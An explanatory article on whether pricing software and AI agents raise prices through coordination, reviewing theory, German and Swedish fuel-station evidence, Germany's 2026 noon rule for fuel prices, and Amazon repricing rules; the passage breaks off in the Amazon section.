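# Price coordination by algorithms: evidence from real markets and what it implies for commerce run by AI agents

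## How pricing software can raise prices, and why this is hard to prove

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend a firm's prices. Fuel stations, online shops and apartment landlords have used it for years. The simplest programs follow a fixed rule, such as "one cent below the cheapest competitor". Others forecast demand or learn by trial and error. By 2017 most online firms tracked their competitors' prices, and two-thirds of those used pricing software, according to a European Commission figure quoted in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026).

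Firms buy pricing software to save labour and keep up with their markets. Economists and competition authorities worry that it may also weaken competition between the firms that use it, so that customers pay more. This worry has grown as firms begin to hand whole pricing decisions to AI agents, which are general-purpose language models that act on instructions with little supervision. Discussions of "price-fixing software" often confuse high prices, coordination and agreement. Sellers can charge high prices without coordinating, and can coordinate without having agreed to do so. Competition law usually prohibits only the agreement, meaning a meeting of minds between competitors.

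### Competitive, supracompetitive and monopoly prices

Suppose two online shops, A and B, sell similar charging cables, which cost them €4 each. A shop's daily sales are 16, minus twice its own price in euros, plus its rival's price. So a shop that raises its price by €1 loses two sales a day, because one customer goes to the rival and one buys nothing.

If B charges €8, A earns the most by charging €8 too. It then sells eight cables and earns €32 a day. At €9 it would sell six and earn €30, and at €7 it would sell ten and also earn €30. The same is true for B, so neither shop has a reason to change its price. We call €8 the competitive price because it results when each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, taking its rivals' prices as given. Economists call this outcome the one-round Nash equilibrium. The competitive price here is twice the cost because the cables differ a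 little and some customers prefer one shop. If the goods were identical, two such sellers would undercut each other until the price fell to cost.

A single owner of both shops would charge €10, the monopoly price, because it maximises the shops' joint profit. Each shop would then sell six cables and earn €36. Any price above €8 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. The shops coordinate if, by any means, they price closer to €10 than they would if each set its price independently.

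At €10, though, each shop is tempted to cut its price. If A drops to €8.50 while B stays at €10, A earns €40.50 and B's earnings fall to €27. Tacit collusion is coordination in which sellers resist this temptation without any agreement, because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) warned in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that the name misleads lawyers, because tacit collusion need not involve any communication or any "collusion" in the legal sense.

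The competitive price also changes with demand. If demand strengthens, so that the 16 in the sales formula becomes 19, the competitive price rises to €9. The same €9 that was supracompetitive last month is now what honest rivals would charge, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

### Four ways in which software changes prices

A repricing rule is a fixed instruction that sets a seller's price from rivals' prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues modelled their version on a commercial tool. The seller picks a starting price, one reaction for when its offer holds the "buy box" (the slot in which a marketplace shows the cheapest offer), and another for when it doesn't. Each reaction can leave the price unchanged, set it to a fixed amount, or set it relative to the seller's own price or the rival's.

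Suppose shop A's software instantly copies shop B's price, while B sets its price by hand to maximize today's profit. B can't win customers from A by cutting its price, because A's price falls too. A €1 cut therefore brings B one extra sale instead of two. B's best price is then €10, the monopoly price, and A matches it. Only A uses software, and the shops have no agreement. "Tacit collusion" is the wrong name for this, because standard models of collusion require every seller to look ahead, and B considers only today's profit. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyze the general case and find that a price-matching algorithm that reacts immediately makes the collusive outcome the only equilibrium.

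The result requires A to commit to its rule as well as to be fast. When B posts €10, A would earn more today by charging €8.50 than by matching, so the rule works only because A leaves it alone. (One vendor's slogan is "set it and forget it".) Without commitment, a fast A picks its most profitable reply to whatever B posts. B foresees this and charges about €8.29, and A replies with about €8.07. Both prices are only slightly above €8, and the faster shop is cheaper and earns more. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two economists, derives the same pattern. With both speed and commitment, the fast seller may push prices so high that consumers fare worse than they would under outright collusion.

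Learning algorithms, which adjust prices by trying them and observing the profit, can also keep prices high. Suppose B installs one while A's matching rule is running and both shops charge €10. The program tries €9.50, which would raise B's profit from €36 to €38.50 if A stayed at €10. But A matches the cut within minutes, B's profit falls to €35.75, and B's program raises its price again. Nobody wrote an instruction to collude, and B's program needs no information about A.

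When both sellers use learning software, the outcome is harder to predict. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and sustained them by punishing deviations with temporary price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) suggests that such programs can also lock in to high prices without any punishment, which would be coordination without tacit collusion. In the critical review *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) doubted that such results would carry over to real markets, because the simulated markets were simple enough for simple algorithms to handle.

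Shared pricing software, one vendor's product that sets or recommends prices for several competitors, raises a more direct concern. To recommend a price for cables, the program needs to know how many sales a shop loses when it charges €1 more. The shop loses two sales if it alone raises its price, but only one if both shops do. The program recommends €8 if it assumes a loss of two sales and €10 if it assumes a loss of one. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that outsiders don't know which kind of calculation is made by RealPage, the dominant American vendor of rent-setting software. It could be based on the demand facing each landlord or on the demand facing all its clients together. If RealPage uses the demand facing all its clients, it is doing what a cartel's organiser does. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) compares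 the arrangement to a wheel, with the software as the hub and the competing firms as the spokes.

In the model in Harrington (2022), *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, a vendor designs pricing software that makes its clients' prices vary more with demand but doesn't raise their average price. Clients pay more for software that makes them more money, which gives the vendor a reason to soften competition. But if the software kept prices high on average, a firm could do well by not buying it and undercutting the firms that had. Making prices vary more with demand earns more when demand is strong and gives no firm a reason to go without the software, though it still leaves consumers worse off. Harrington assumes, largely for legal reasons, that the vendor's fee doesn't depend on clients' profits and that the software can't price differently when it knows that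 a rival also uses it. Without these restrictions, the vendor could act as a cartel manager.

Pricing software may raise prices even when firms don't share a vendor. Algorithms that learned from similar data, or that build on the same pre-trained model, tend to make the same predictions about customers. In the model of *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), consumers are always worse off when competing firms' algorithms are more closely correlated. But pooled data can also change prices without collusion, because firms that know more about the market will price differently even if each acts only in its own interest. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates this "information effect" from a "collusion effect".

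The remaining mechanism involves no coordination. Software can respond sooner to changes in demand. A shop that sets prices by hand may leave them at €8 through a boom in which the competitive price is €9, and through a slump in which it is €7. Software would raise prices in the boom and lower them in the slump, which Calder-Wang and Kim call "responsive pricing". A customer who sees only the boom will correctly conclude that the software raised prices, even though competition is as strong as ever.

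### Why the speed of reaction matters

The role of speed in tacit collusion is easiest to see with identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. At the high price each of two sellers earns 50 a day. One of them undercuts by a hair and earns 100 a day until the other reacts, T days later. A price war of L days follows, in which neither earns anything, and then both return to the high price. Over the whole episode the undercutter makes 100T. Sticking to the high price would have made 50(T + L). Leaving interest aside, undercutting pays only if

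100T > 50(T + L), which is the same as T > L.

A seller who checks rivals' prices once a week must therefore threaten a price war of at least a week, while one whose software reacts in ten minutes needs to threaten only ten minutes. In those ten minutes, a rival can gain at most about 0.35 by undercutting. Undercutting is harder to deter when there are more sellers, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain. With five sellers splitting the same 100 a day, the price war has to last four times as long as the reaction time.

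Punishment can deter undercutting without wiping out all profit. In the cable market, an undercutter gains €4.50 for each day of delay and loses €4 for each day of a price war at the competitive price, so a war slightly longer than the delay is enough.

Textbook versions of this argument usually assume that a price war never ends, in which case the speed of retaliation hardly matters. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, two sellers can hold the high price as long as money that arrives after the delay before retaliation is worth at least half as much as money today. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, they could do so even with a delay of seven years. Real price wars are short. They cost the seller who retaliates as much as the one who cut prices, and a seller who can't see rivals' prices will sometimes start one by mistake, because a slow week looks the same as a rival's secret discount.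 Sellers therefore want price wars to last only as long as needed to deter price cuts. Software changes this calculation by shortening the delay and, if prices are public, removing the mistakes.

Coordination is harder to sustain when sales are large and infrequent. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the American government buying vaccines in bulk, which replaces many small auctions with a few large ones. A bidder then has more to gain from undercutting its rivals, and the rivals have to wait longer to retaliate.

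None of this explains how sellers get to the high price in the first place, because a fast reaction protects whatever price they already charge. In an experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, two sellers with no costs compete for one sale per period over 50 periods, at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. Each seller commits to a repricing rule beforehand, and the rules allow 67,068 distinct strategies. The team computed the profits from every pairing and found that each price from 2 to 10 could persist as an equilibrium, even though the software and its speed were the same in every case.

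When people built the pricing rules themselves, prices depended mostly on where they started. Ready-made cooperative rules and warnings about price wars led participants to choose higher starting prices and more lenient reactions, and the average price then stayed roughly flat. Real sellers have no common starting signal. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models sellers who all understand that they should match a price increase but don't know who should go first, or how far. They reach higher prices, but fall short of the best that collusion could give them. The fast matching rule against a short-sighted rival is a partial exception, since the rival raises its own price to €10 to earn more.

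### Three obstacles to proof

Economists studying whether software raised prices in a real market would like records of who installed it and when, but these seldom exist, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. They instead inferred when German fuel stations adopted the software from sudden changes in how a station priced, such as how often it changed its price each day. Calder-Wang and Kim pieced together landlords' adoption dates from archived web pages, press releases and social media. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had direct records of adoption by individual Swedish fuel stations.

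Mistakes in the list of adopters usually make an effect look smaller than it is, because they put some adopters among the non-adopters and vice versa. Inferring adoption from pricing behaviour carries a further risk, because a station that changed its prices more often for some other reason, such as a new manager, will be counted as an adopter.

The next obstacle is that sellers that adopt pricing software aren't a random sample. They may have better managers or be in areas where demand is growing, either of which would raise their margins even without the software. Comparing the same seller before and after adoption removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but not of changes that happen at the same time as adoption. To deal with those changes, economists look for an "instrument", something that makes a seller more likely to adopt the software but doesn't otherwise affect its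 prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the adoption decision of the fuel brand's headquarters, reasoning that a head office doesn't know what is changing at a particular station. That is sensible, but it would fail if headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

Software can raise prices by improving forecasts or by weakening competition, so even a reliable estimate of the increase doesn't show why it happened. The most useful studies look for settings where the two should have different effects.

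Markets with a single seller offer one way to separate better forecasting from softer competition. A monopolist can benefit from better forecasts but has no competition to soften, so if software raises margins only where there are rivals, forecasting is a poor explanation. The comparison also helps a little with the selection problem, because good managers should raise margins in one-seller markets too. It isn't conclusive, because software that tracks rivals has nothing to track in a monopoly market and might be less useful there for reasons unrelated to collusion.

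In markets with two sellers, researchers can compare margins when one seller uses pricing software with margins when both do. If the software does nothing more than forecast well, the first adopter should benefit whether or not its rival follows. If two programs have to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, margins should rise only once both sellers have one. Under the one-sided matching rule, margins should rise after the first adoption. But Brown and MacKay noted that a rise that appears only after both sellers adopt the software could come from collusion or from both sellers' commitment to rules that react to each other.

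Punishment for a price cut is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, because in both cases a seller answers the cut with one of its own. If B goes from €10 to €8.50, A's most profitable reply is about €8.13, so A would make that cut even if it had no intention of punishing B. Dorner therefore treats only costly punishment as strong evidence, meaning a cut deeper than the seller's own short-term interest would justify. If high prices can lock in without punishment, as in *Learning to Charge More*, this test will miss them.

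Prices can also be compared during downturns. The table shows what two shops would charge for a cable at three levels of demand if they left their prices alone, if software adjusted each shop's price separately, and if software maximised their joint profit.

| Demand (first number in the sales formula) | Prices left alone | Each shop for itself | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (13) | €8 | €7 | €8.50 |
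| Normal (16) | €8 | €8 | €10 |
| Strong (19) | €8 | €9 | €11.50 |

In a boom, both kinds of software charge more than the shops that left their prices alone, so the two can't be distinguished by comparing their prices with those shops' prices. In a slump, responsive software charges less than the €8 those shops still charge, while coordinating software charges more. Calder-Wang and Kim use this contrast to test for responsive pricing in apartment rents, but the test can't rule out coordination. Software that charged €7.50 in the slump would undercut the unchanged shops, yet its price would still be supracompetitive because rivals acting independently would charge €7.

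They also compare neighbourhoods with few and with many users of the same software. As the share of users grows, responsive pricing should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, while coordination should raise rents and leave more apartments empty. But a rise in costs that affects all the users at once also raises rents and leaves more apartments empty. In the cable market, suppose that an economist observes a price of €9 and seven sales a day at each shop. The shops would produce this result if they coordinated on a price halfway between €8 and €10, or if they competed and a cable cost them €5.50 instead of €4.

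A conduct test tries to distinguish between these explanations. The economist estimates demand, computes the costs that each theory of pricing would imply, and checks which set of costs is more believable. For the observed price of €9, independent pricing implies a cost of €5.50 and full joint-profit pricing implies a cost of €2. The result depends on how well the economist has estimated demand and what else they can learn about costs, which sellers rarely publish.

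## Fuel stations before and after pricing software

Costs are easier to find in retail fuel. Traders quote wholesale prices for petrol and diesel every working day, so an economist who also knows the pump price and the taxes can calculate a station's margin without estimating demand. Pump prices are public in Germany, where stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority, since August 2013. The authority passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems, so both drivers and competing stations can see them.

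Assad and colleagues used these prices for the first study of how competition changes when pricing software spreads through a whole market, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. The data cover every German station from January 2016 to December 2018. The market is concentrated. According to the article's December 2020 draft, six brands sold 84 percent of the fuel in 2019, with Aral and Shell at about a fifth each.

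### Finding the software in the price data

Trade publications reported that AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Clark and Ershov, two of the article's four authors, say vendors promised a program that trains on past prices, sales and costs, sets a price, and uses the resulting sales in its next decision. The vendors also said most customers let it run without human intervention. Nobody published a list of the software's customers, so the team had to infer from prices which stations had adopted it.

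They measured four things at each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it reacted when a competitor changed price
- how strongly it reacted to jumps in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to the local weather

For each measure, they compared the station's behaviour before and after every week, and took the week with the statistically clearest difference as the break. A station that made five price changes a day until June 2017 and nine a day from then on would have its break in June. Because a single break can have many causes, the team counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

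The team's instrument was the brand's decision to adopt pricing software. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. Brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, and a high share suggests that headquarters was doing so again. In the December 2020 draft, they also used the quality of the local broadband connection as an instrument, because most pricing software runs in the cloud. The results were similar but somewhat larger.

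### Margins rose where every station adopted

Adoption of pricing software raised margins by about 15 percent, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted article. The figures in the December 2020 draft imply a typical margin of eight or nine cents a litre, so the increase is a little over one cent a litre, or about 65 cents on a 50-litre tank.

Adopting pricing software did not increase margins at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The increase was almost 40 percent, or more than three cents a litre, compared with markets where none did.

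By the previous section's tests, these results are evidence against better forecasting and a one-sided matching rule as explanations. They are consistent with two programs that have each learned not to undercut, but also with Brown and MacKay's alternative, in which two fixed rules react to each other.

The 40 percent figure applies to a small part of the market. If a fifth of stations adopt the software and are spread evenly, both stations will have it in only one two-station market out of 25. It is also somewhat uncertain which stations compete with each other. The December 2020 draft treated each postcode as a market, so a "monopolist" could have had a rival just across the postcode boundary. Such mistakes would tend to make the difference between monopolists and other stations look smaller, so the true difference may be larger.

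The team also found that stations whose local competitors had all adopted pricing software became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov liken this to a punishment or price-matching strategy. Part of the finding is built into the method, since a station could count as an adopter partly because it had started reacting faster. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative because it isn't built in. Still, matching a cut falls short of the costly punishment that Dorner asks for.

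The estimates changed between versions of the study. An early working paper listed under Assad's name gave an increase of 9 percent in markets with competition and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software. The table compares the December 2020 draft with the final results.

| | December 2020 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of pricing behaviour | three | four |
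| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Margin increase after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Increase where every station adopted | about 38% (two-station markets) | almost 40% (two- and three-station markets) |
| Increase where only some adopted | none | none |

The main pattern, that margins rise only if all local competitors adopt the software, appeared in every version of the paper. This is reassuring because the team replaced some of its measures and cut the list of adopters by a third between versions. A more accurate list would by itself tend to increase the estimated effect, which may be why the estimate rose from 9 to 15 percent.

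In the December 2020 draft, the team reported that margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, and took this as a sign that the programs needed time to learn. This was the most direct evidence that the software had learned to avoid competition, since fixed rules should raise margins as soon as both stations switch them on. But the result is less secure than the others, because neither the published abstract nor Clark and Ershov's summary repeats it, and it relied on a short period. A station that adopted in mid-2017 reached the one-year mark only about six months before the data ended. Without this result, the study still shows that margins rose where competitors adopted together, but it provides much less evidence of how this happened.

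### What else the breaks could mark

All of this assumes that the breaks mark the arrival of AI software. In their 2022 paper on the method, Assad and colleagues wrote that the technology was "supposedly" introduced in 2017.

Coincidence could explain why some stations were classified as adopters. Every series has a week where the difference between before and after is greatest, even if nothing happened that week. If a station's four break weeks were scattered at random over three years, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other about a quarter of the time. Ignoring breaks that aren't statistically significant removes some of these coincidences, but classifying 20 percent of stations as adopters doesn't show on its own that 20 percent bought pricing software.

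The timing is better evidence, because random breaks wouldn't cluster in the summer of 2017. But a gradual trend could produce such a cluster. If a station changes its prices slightly more often every month, the week that best divides "before" from "after" is the middle one, and the middle of January 2016 to December 2018 is the end of June 2017. German stations did change their prices more and more often, from one or two times a day when the public price register started to about 20 by 2024, according to the Swedish Competition Authority report *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024). A test that allows for each station's trend would avoid the problem. But a trend doesn't easily explain why margins rose only where all the local stations showed a break.

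A policy change at a brand's headquarters is harder to rule out. Suppose a head office told its stations in June 2017 to check competitors' prices every hour and to stop starting price wars. The stations would change their prices more often and react faster, so two of the four measures would show breaks at the same time. The brand's share of "adopters" would jump and margins would rise without any AI. The brand instrument doesn't correct for this error because the team calculated it from the same breaks. The broadband instrument does so at least partly, so its similar result matters more than its use as a robustness check suggests. However, areas with fast internet may differ from others in ways that affect fuel margins.

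The breaks could also indicate simpler software. A repricing rule that checks competitors every few minutes would change prices more often and react faster. It probably wouldn't respond to the weather, but it could still pass the test, which required only two breaks out of four.

It is also not known which vendor each station used. If two competitors bought the same program, the rise in margins might come from shared pricing software. If they bought different ones, the programs must have reached higher prices by reacting to each other. The two cases call for different policies, and Clark and Ershov asked competition authorities to take a census of fuel stations' pricing software. They also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm in their study. (A later section covers a lawsuit against Kalibrate, a vendor of such software.)

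### Sweden, where adoption was on record

Friberg knew which algorithm each Swedish station used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI. After adopting it, these stations changed their prices much more often, and their average margins fell somewhat. They charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. This looks like the responsive pricing described in the previous section.

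However, three of the four major chains used fixed-rule pricing software from outside vendors. Friberg also found signs that algorithms followed price cuts faster than people did at pairs of stations with no other competitor within a ten-minute drive.

Despite their apparent conflict, the Swedish and German studies roughly agree about stations that adopt AI pricing while their neighbours do not. The German study also found no increase in margins for these stations. Sweden had only a handful of AI stations, so few can have had another as their nearest competitor, and Friberg's results mostly describe adoption by one station alone. They therefore provide almost no evidence about adoption by neighbouring competitors, where Assad and colleagues found their large effect.

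The comparison groups differ too. Swedish stations that switched to AI had often been competing with stations that used fixed rules, and may have used such rules themselves. If fixed rules had already softened competition, AI would have had less room to soften it further. In Germany, the team compared adopters with stations whose pricing showed no sudden change, some of which may have used simple software all along.

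Swedish stations also had an older way of moving their prices together. Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, whose project Friberg advised, report that four companies sell about three-quarters of the country's petrol and diesel. For years, the largest companies published recommended prices on their websites. Circle K moved first, and two of the others usually followed within an hour. Pump prices then jumped to the new level and sank back at different speeds in different towns until the next change. The authority judged price competition to be fairly limited. In December 2024 it closed its investigation after three of the companies promised to stop publishing the recommended prices. In a market like this, a program that learns by trial and error might well learn that undercutting neighbours is profitable while they wait for the next signal from head office. That would explain the lower margins, although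 nobody has tested it.

Finally, the German adopters may not have been using AI. Stations matched price cuts faster in both countries, and in Sweden nearly all the algorithms were fixed rules. So faster matching, which is central to the German argument for tacit collusion, doesn't require a program that learns. If many of the German breaks marked the arrival of rules like the Swedish ones, the German finding would be about what happens when neighbouring stations all react quickly, which is closer to the theory of Brown and MacKay than to the simulations of Calvano and colleagues.

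Friberg knew who had the software but had very few AI users, while Assad and colleagues had thousands of apparent users but had to guess who they were. A study with records like the Swedish ones, from a market where AI software is common, would resolve much of the uncertainty these two studies leave.

### Why fuel prices go round in cycles

In many countries, fuel prices repeatedly rise steeply and then fall slowly, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Suppose that two stations face each other across a road, that fuel costs them €1.60 a litre including tax, and that drivers go to whichever is cheaper. If both charge €1.80, either can take all the customers by dropping to €1.79. The other then drops to €1.78, and the cuts continue until the price is near €1.60 and another cut would gain nothing. Both stations would now like to return to €1.80, but each would prefer the other to go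 first, because the one that raises its price loses its customers until the other follows. Eventually one of them does raise its price, the other raises its own to just below that, and the cuts begin again.

The average margin over a cycle depends on how high prices jump, how fast they fall, and how long they stay at the bottom. Fast software affects all three. It makes prices fall faster, which is good for drivers. But it also means that the first station to raise its price loses customers for a few minutes instead of half a day, so prices may spend less time near cost. Either effect could be larger. This is another reason for caution about the German finding on price cuts, since stations that match each other's cuts within minutes could just be going through the cycle faster.

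Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that German fuel prices went from one cycle a day to seven or eight by early 2026, with each station changing its price more than 20 times a day. Drivers had several chances a day to fill up at the bottom of a cycle, but they could not easily tell when those would come.

### Germany's noon rule

On 1 April 2026 Germany restricted this kind of pricing by law. Under the text printed by the Bundestag, the German parliament, stations may raise their prices only once per calendar day, at 12:00, but may cut them at any time. The limit on increases also applies to companies that set prices on a station's behalf.

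The government copied the idea from Austria, which has had a similar rule since 2011, and introduced it during an oil crisis. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran had begun on 28 February, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil trade. By mid-March petrol cost about €2.20 a litre (Gregor 2026, *High Noon*).

Gregor compared fuel prices on 31 March and 1 April. Price changes per station fell from about 20 to about six. One large increase at noon replaced many small ones, and prices then fell more slowly than they had the day before. Petrol cost more than the day before in six of the eight three-hour periods, by up to six cents. Two days are too few to separate the rule's effect from everything else that was moving fuel prices that week.

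Jung and colleagues, from the ZEW research institute in Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), extended the comparison to the two weeks before and after the change, at about 15,000 stations. They calculated each station's margin as the price without taxes minus the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading area, averaged over three days. They then tested whether margins departed from their earlier level and trend on 1 April, allowing for weekdays and holidays.

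Petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre. The estimates ranged from 5.7 to 6.4 cents, depending on which of these allowances the team made, with a standard error of a little over one cent. The increase peaked at about eight cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled slightly below six. For diesel the estimates were between two and three cents, but diesel margins had varied so much before the rule that these estimates could just as well be noise.

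The rule did make prices easier to predict, because the seven or eight daily peaks became one. Petrol was cheapest from about 7 a.m. until noon and most expensive between noon and 4 p.m. This helped drivers who could choose when to buy and hurt those who couldn't. The six-cent figure is an average of posted prices, so if many people switched to buying in the morning, the average price drivers paid rose by less.

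Small and independent brands raised their petrol margins the most, by up to seven cents, while the largest chains raised theirs by about 0.8 cents less. Justus Haucap, a co-author of the study, suggested in ZEW's press release, *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, that large companies were holding back because they are more likely to attract the competition authority's attention. Margins also rose more in the south than in the west. The study contradicts itself on eastern Germany. Its introduction describes the effect there as weaker or absent, but its estimates show petrol margins rising more there than in the west.

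The main weakness is the lack of a control group. The rule took effect at every station in the country on the same day, so the estimate depends on the assumption that margins would otherwise have continued as before. That is a strong assumption because the oil market was in turmoil that April. Two measures strengthening the Bundeskartellamt's powers over fuel companies also took effect that day. If anything, they should have lowered margins, but comparing margins before and after that date can't separate their effects from that of the noon rule.

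The government's figures are less alarming. In May, replying to questions from members of parliament, the Bundesregierung reported in its *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026) that price changes had fallen from 20–22 a day to six or seven. The gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped to roughly its late-March level. Jung and colleagues, however, still found petrol margins almost six cents higher in mid-April.

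The two accounts may be measuring different things. The government's reply doesn't separate petrol from diesel at this point or name the wholesale price it used. It mentions that the gap between crude oil and wholesale petrol prices widened in early April and stayed wide. If it used German wholesale prices, and these rose relative to Rotterdam prices, then part of the six cents went to refiners and wholesalers rather than stations, and a rule about pump prices would be unlikely to explain that part.

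Later assessments have added little on price levels. The Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a summary of its July report on the fuel market, confirmed that prices fluctuated much less. A longer comparison is harder because the government cut fuel taxes for two months from 1 May, so any estimate must separate the effect of the rule from that of the tax cut. The law requires a formal evaluation after one year.

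The government reported that fewer than 3 percent of price changes broke the rule in the first month, and that well over 90 percent of those took place within half an hour of noon. The question answered in *Höhere Kraftstoffpreise nur um 12 Uhr* (2026), from the state government of Lower Saxony, cites a report that almost a fifth of stations had broken the rule. Both figures can be correct, because a station that broke the rule once in hundreds of price changes still counts toward that fifth.

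The rule has since lost support. In August about two-thirds of the independent stations in a trade association's survey wanted it abolished, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*, even though their margins had risen most in April. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, considered abolishing the rule in September at Schleswig-Holstein's request. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) noted that the hoped-for lower prices had not come. The government now plans a price cap from January 2027. The research institute RWI calculated in *Geplanter Spritpreisdeckel würde vor allem tägliche Preisspitzen begrenzen* (2026) that such a cap would have saved an average driver between two and just over five euros a year in 2025 and 2026.

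### What the noon rule tests

The noon rule slowed only price increases, so it doesn't show what would happen if pricing software were slowed in both directions. Stations now change their prices a third as often and margins have gone up, but those results don't establish that faster pricing was good for competition.

The previous section showed that undercutting is profitable only if rivals take longer to react than the resulting price war lasts. The noon rule leaves the reaction time at a few minutes, because stations can still cut prices at any time. But it lengthens the price war, because no station can raise its price again before the next noon. A station that undercuts its neighbours at 2 p.m. gets a few minutes of extra sales and then up to 22 hours at the lower price. So if stations were already holding prices up by threatening to match cuts, the rule strengthened that threat.

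The threat of a price war weakens as noon approaches, because a war that starts at 11:50 a.m. is over in ten minutes. This would make prices high in the afternoon and low in the late morning, which is the pattern Jung and colleagues found. But ordinary undercutting after one big daily price increase would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that stations are coordinating.

Noon also gives every station a common time to raise its price, so none has to go first. Gregor pointed out that this could help stations coordinate without an agreement. Earlier research by Andreoli-Versbach and Franck on the Italian petrol market found that rare, large price changes can help sellers coordinate.

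However, prices could also rise without coordination. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, modelled a station with no competitors over two periods after noon, each of which could be slow or busy. Because the station can cut its price later but can't raise it, it has a reason to start high.

Suppose a station's most profitable margin is six cents in a slow period and ten cents in a busy one. The first period is slow, and the later one is equally likely to be slow or busy. Without the rule, the station sets a margin of six cents at first and either six or ten later. With the rule, it starts at about 7.3 cents because it can't raise its margin later. It then stays at 7.3 if the later period is busy and drops to six if it is slow. The average margin is seven cents in both cases, but drivers are better off with the rule because they pay less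 in the busy period, when they buy most.

In Denter's model, the average price rises only if the best margin in a busy period is more than three times that in a slow one, and a busy period is likely enough. The station then charges the full busy-period price from the start. With the linear demand that Denter assumes, that price is so high that the station sells nothing while business is slow. German stations kept selling petrol on the afternoon of 1 April, so this version of the model doesn't explain a six-cent increase. Stations do have a reason to start high, though, and it would probably remain in a model with competitors.

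Austria's longer experience doesn't settle the question either. Denter cites a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller in which the Austrian rule tended to raise prices, but also a study by Becker and colleagues that found it had lowered them, especially for petrol. The two countries' rules also differ. Germany's public register shows all stations, while Austria's shows only the cheaper half, as Jung and colleagues note, so a station there has to price low to appear.

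A better test of the effect of software's speed would be a rule that slows price cuts as well as increases, such as one that lets stations change prices only at fixed hours. A station that undercut its rivals would then win customers for hours before they could respond. The noon rule could still be informative if somebody compared stations that use pricing software with stations that don't. Jung and colleagues split their sample by brand size, region and time of day, but had no information about software use. The census that Clark and Ershov called for in 2023 would have supplied it.

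## Repricing software in online retail

The German fuel data did not show which stations used pricing software, so this had to be inferred from prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, uses better records, from a company that sells repricing software to independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. They list which offers the software priced, by which rule, and when.

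### Why it pays to undercut by a cent

Amazon puts all offers for the same product on one page, but few customers compare them. The seller who holds the buy box gets most of the business, because more than 80 percent of purchases go through it, according to an estimate cited in *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024).

The cheapest offer usually wins the buy box, but not always. The Dutch marketplace Bol.com tells its sellers in *The buy box* that it considers price, delivery promise and quality. Li and Shakhgildyan (2026) studied products that Amazon itself had begun to sell. Amazon won the buy box in over 70 percent of cases, although it had priced new models far above the prevailing level.

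Small price differences shift a lot of demand between independent sellers. Musolff found that a seller loses more than half its demand when a rival cuts its price by 1 percent. In the cable market of the first section, the same cut would reduce the other seller's sales by 1 percent. Suppose two sellers each sell ten phone cases a day at €20, and each case costs them €15. Each seller makes a daily profit of €50. If one cuts its price to €19.80 and takes six of the other's customers, its profit rises to €76.80 and the other's falls to €20.

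Sellers automate this contest with a repricing rule. Whenever one of a product's twenty cheapest offers changes, Amazon notifies the repricing company within seconds. The company's software applies the seller's rule and sends back a new price. The seller usually chooses how far to undercut, a minimum price, and what to do when undercutting would breach that minimum. With a one-cent undercut and a minimum of €16, the software sets a price of €19.49 when a rival charges €19.50, but goes no lower than €16 if the rival drops to €15.80. In Musolff's data, the median price change was two cents, and 78 percent of changes were cuts.

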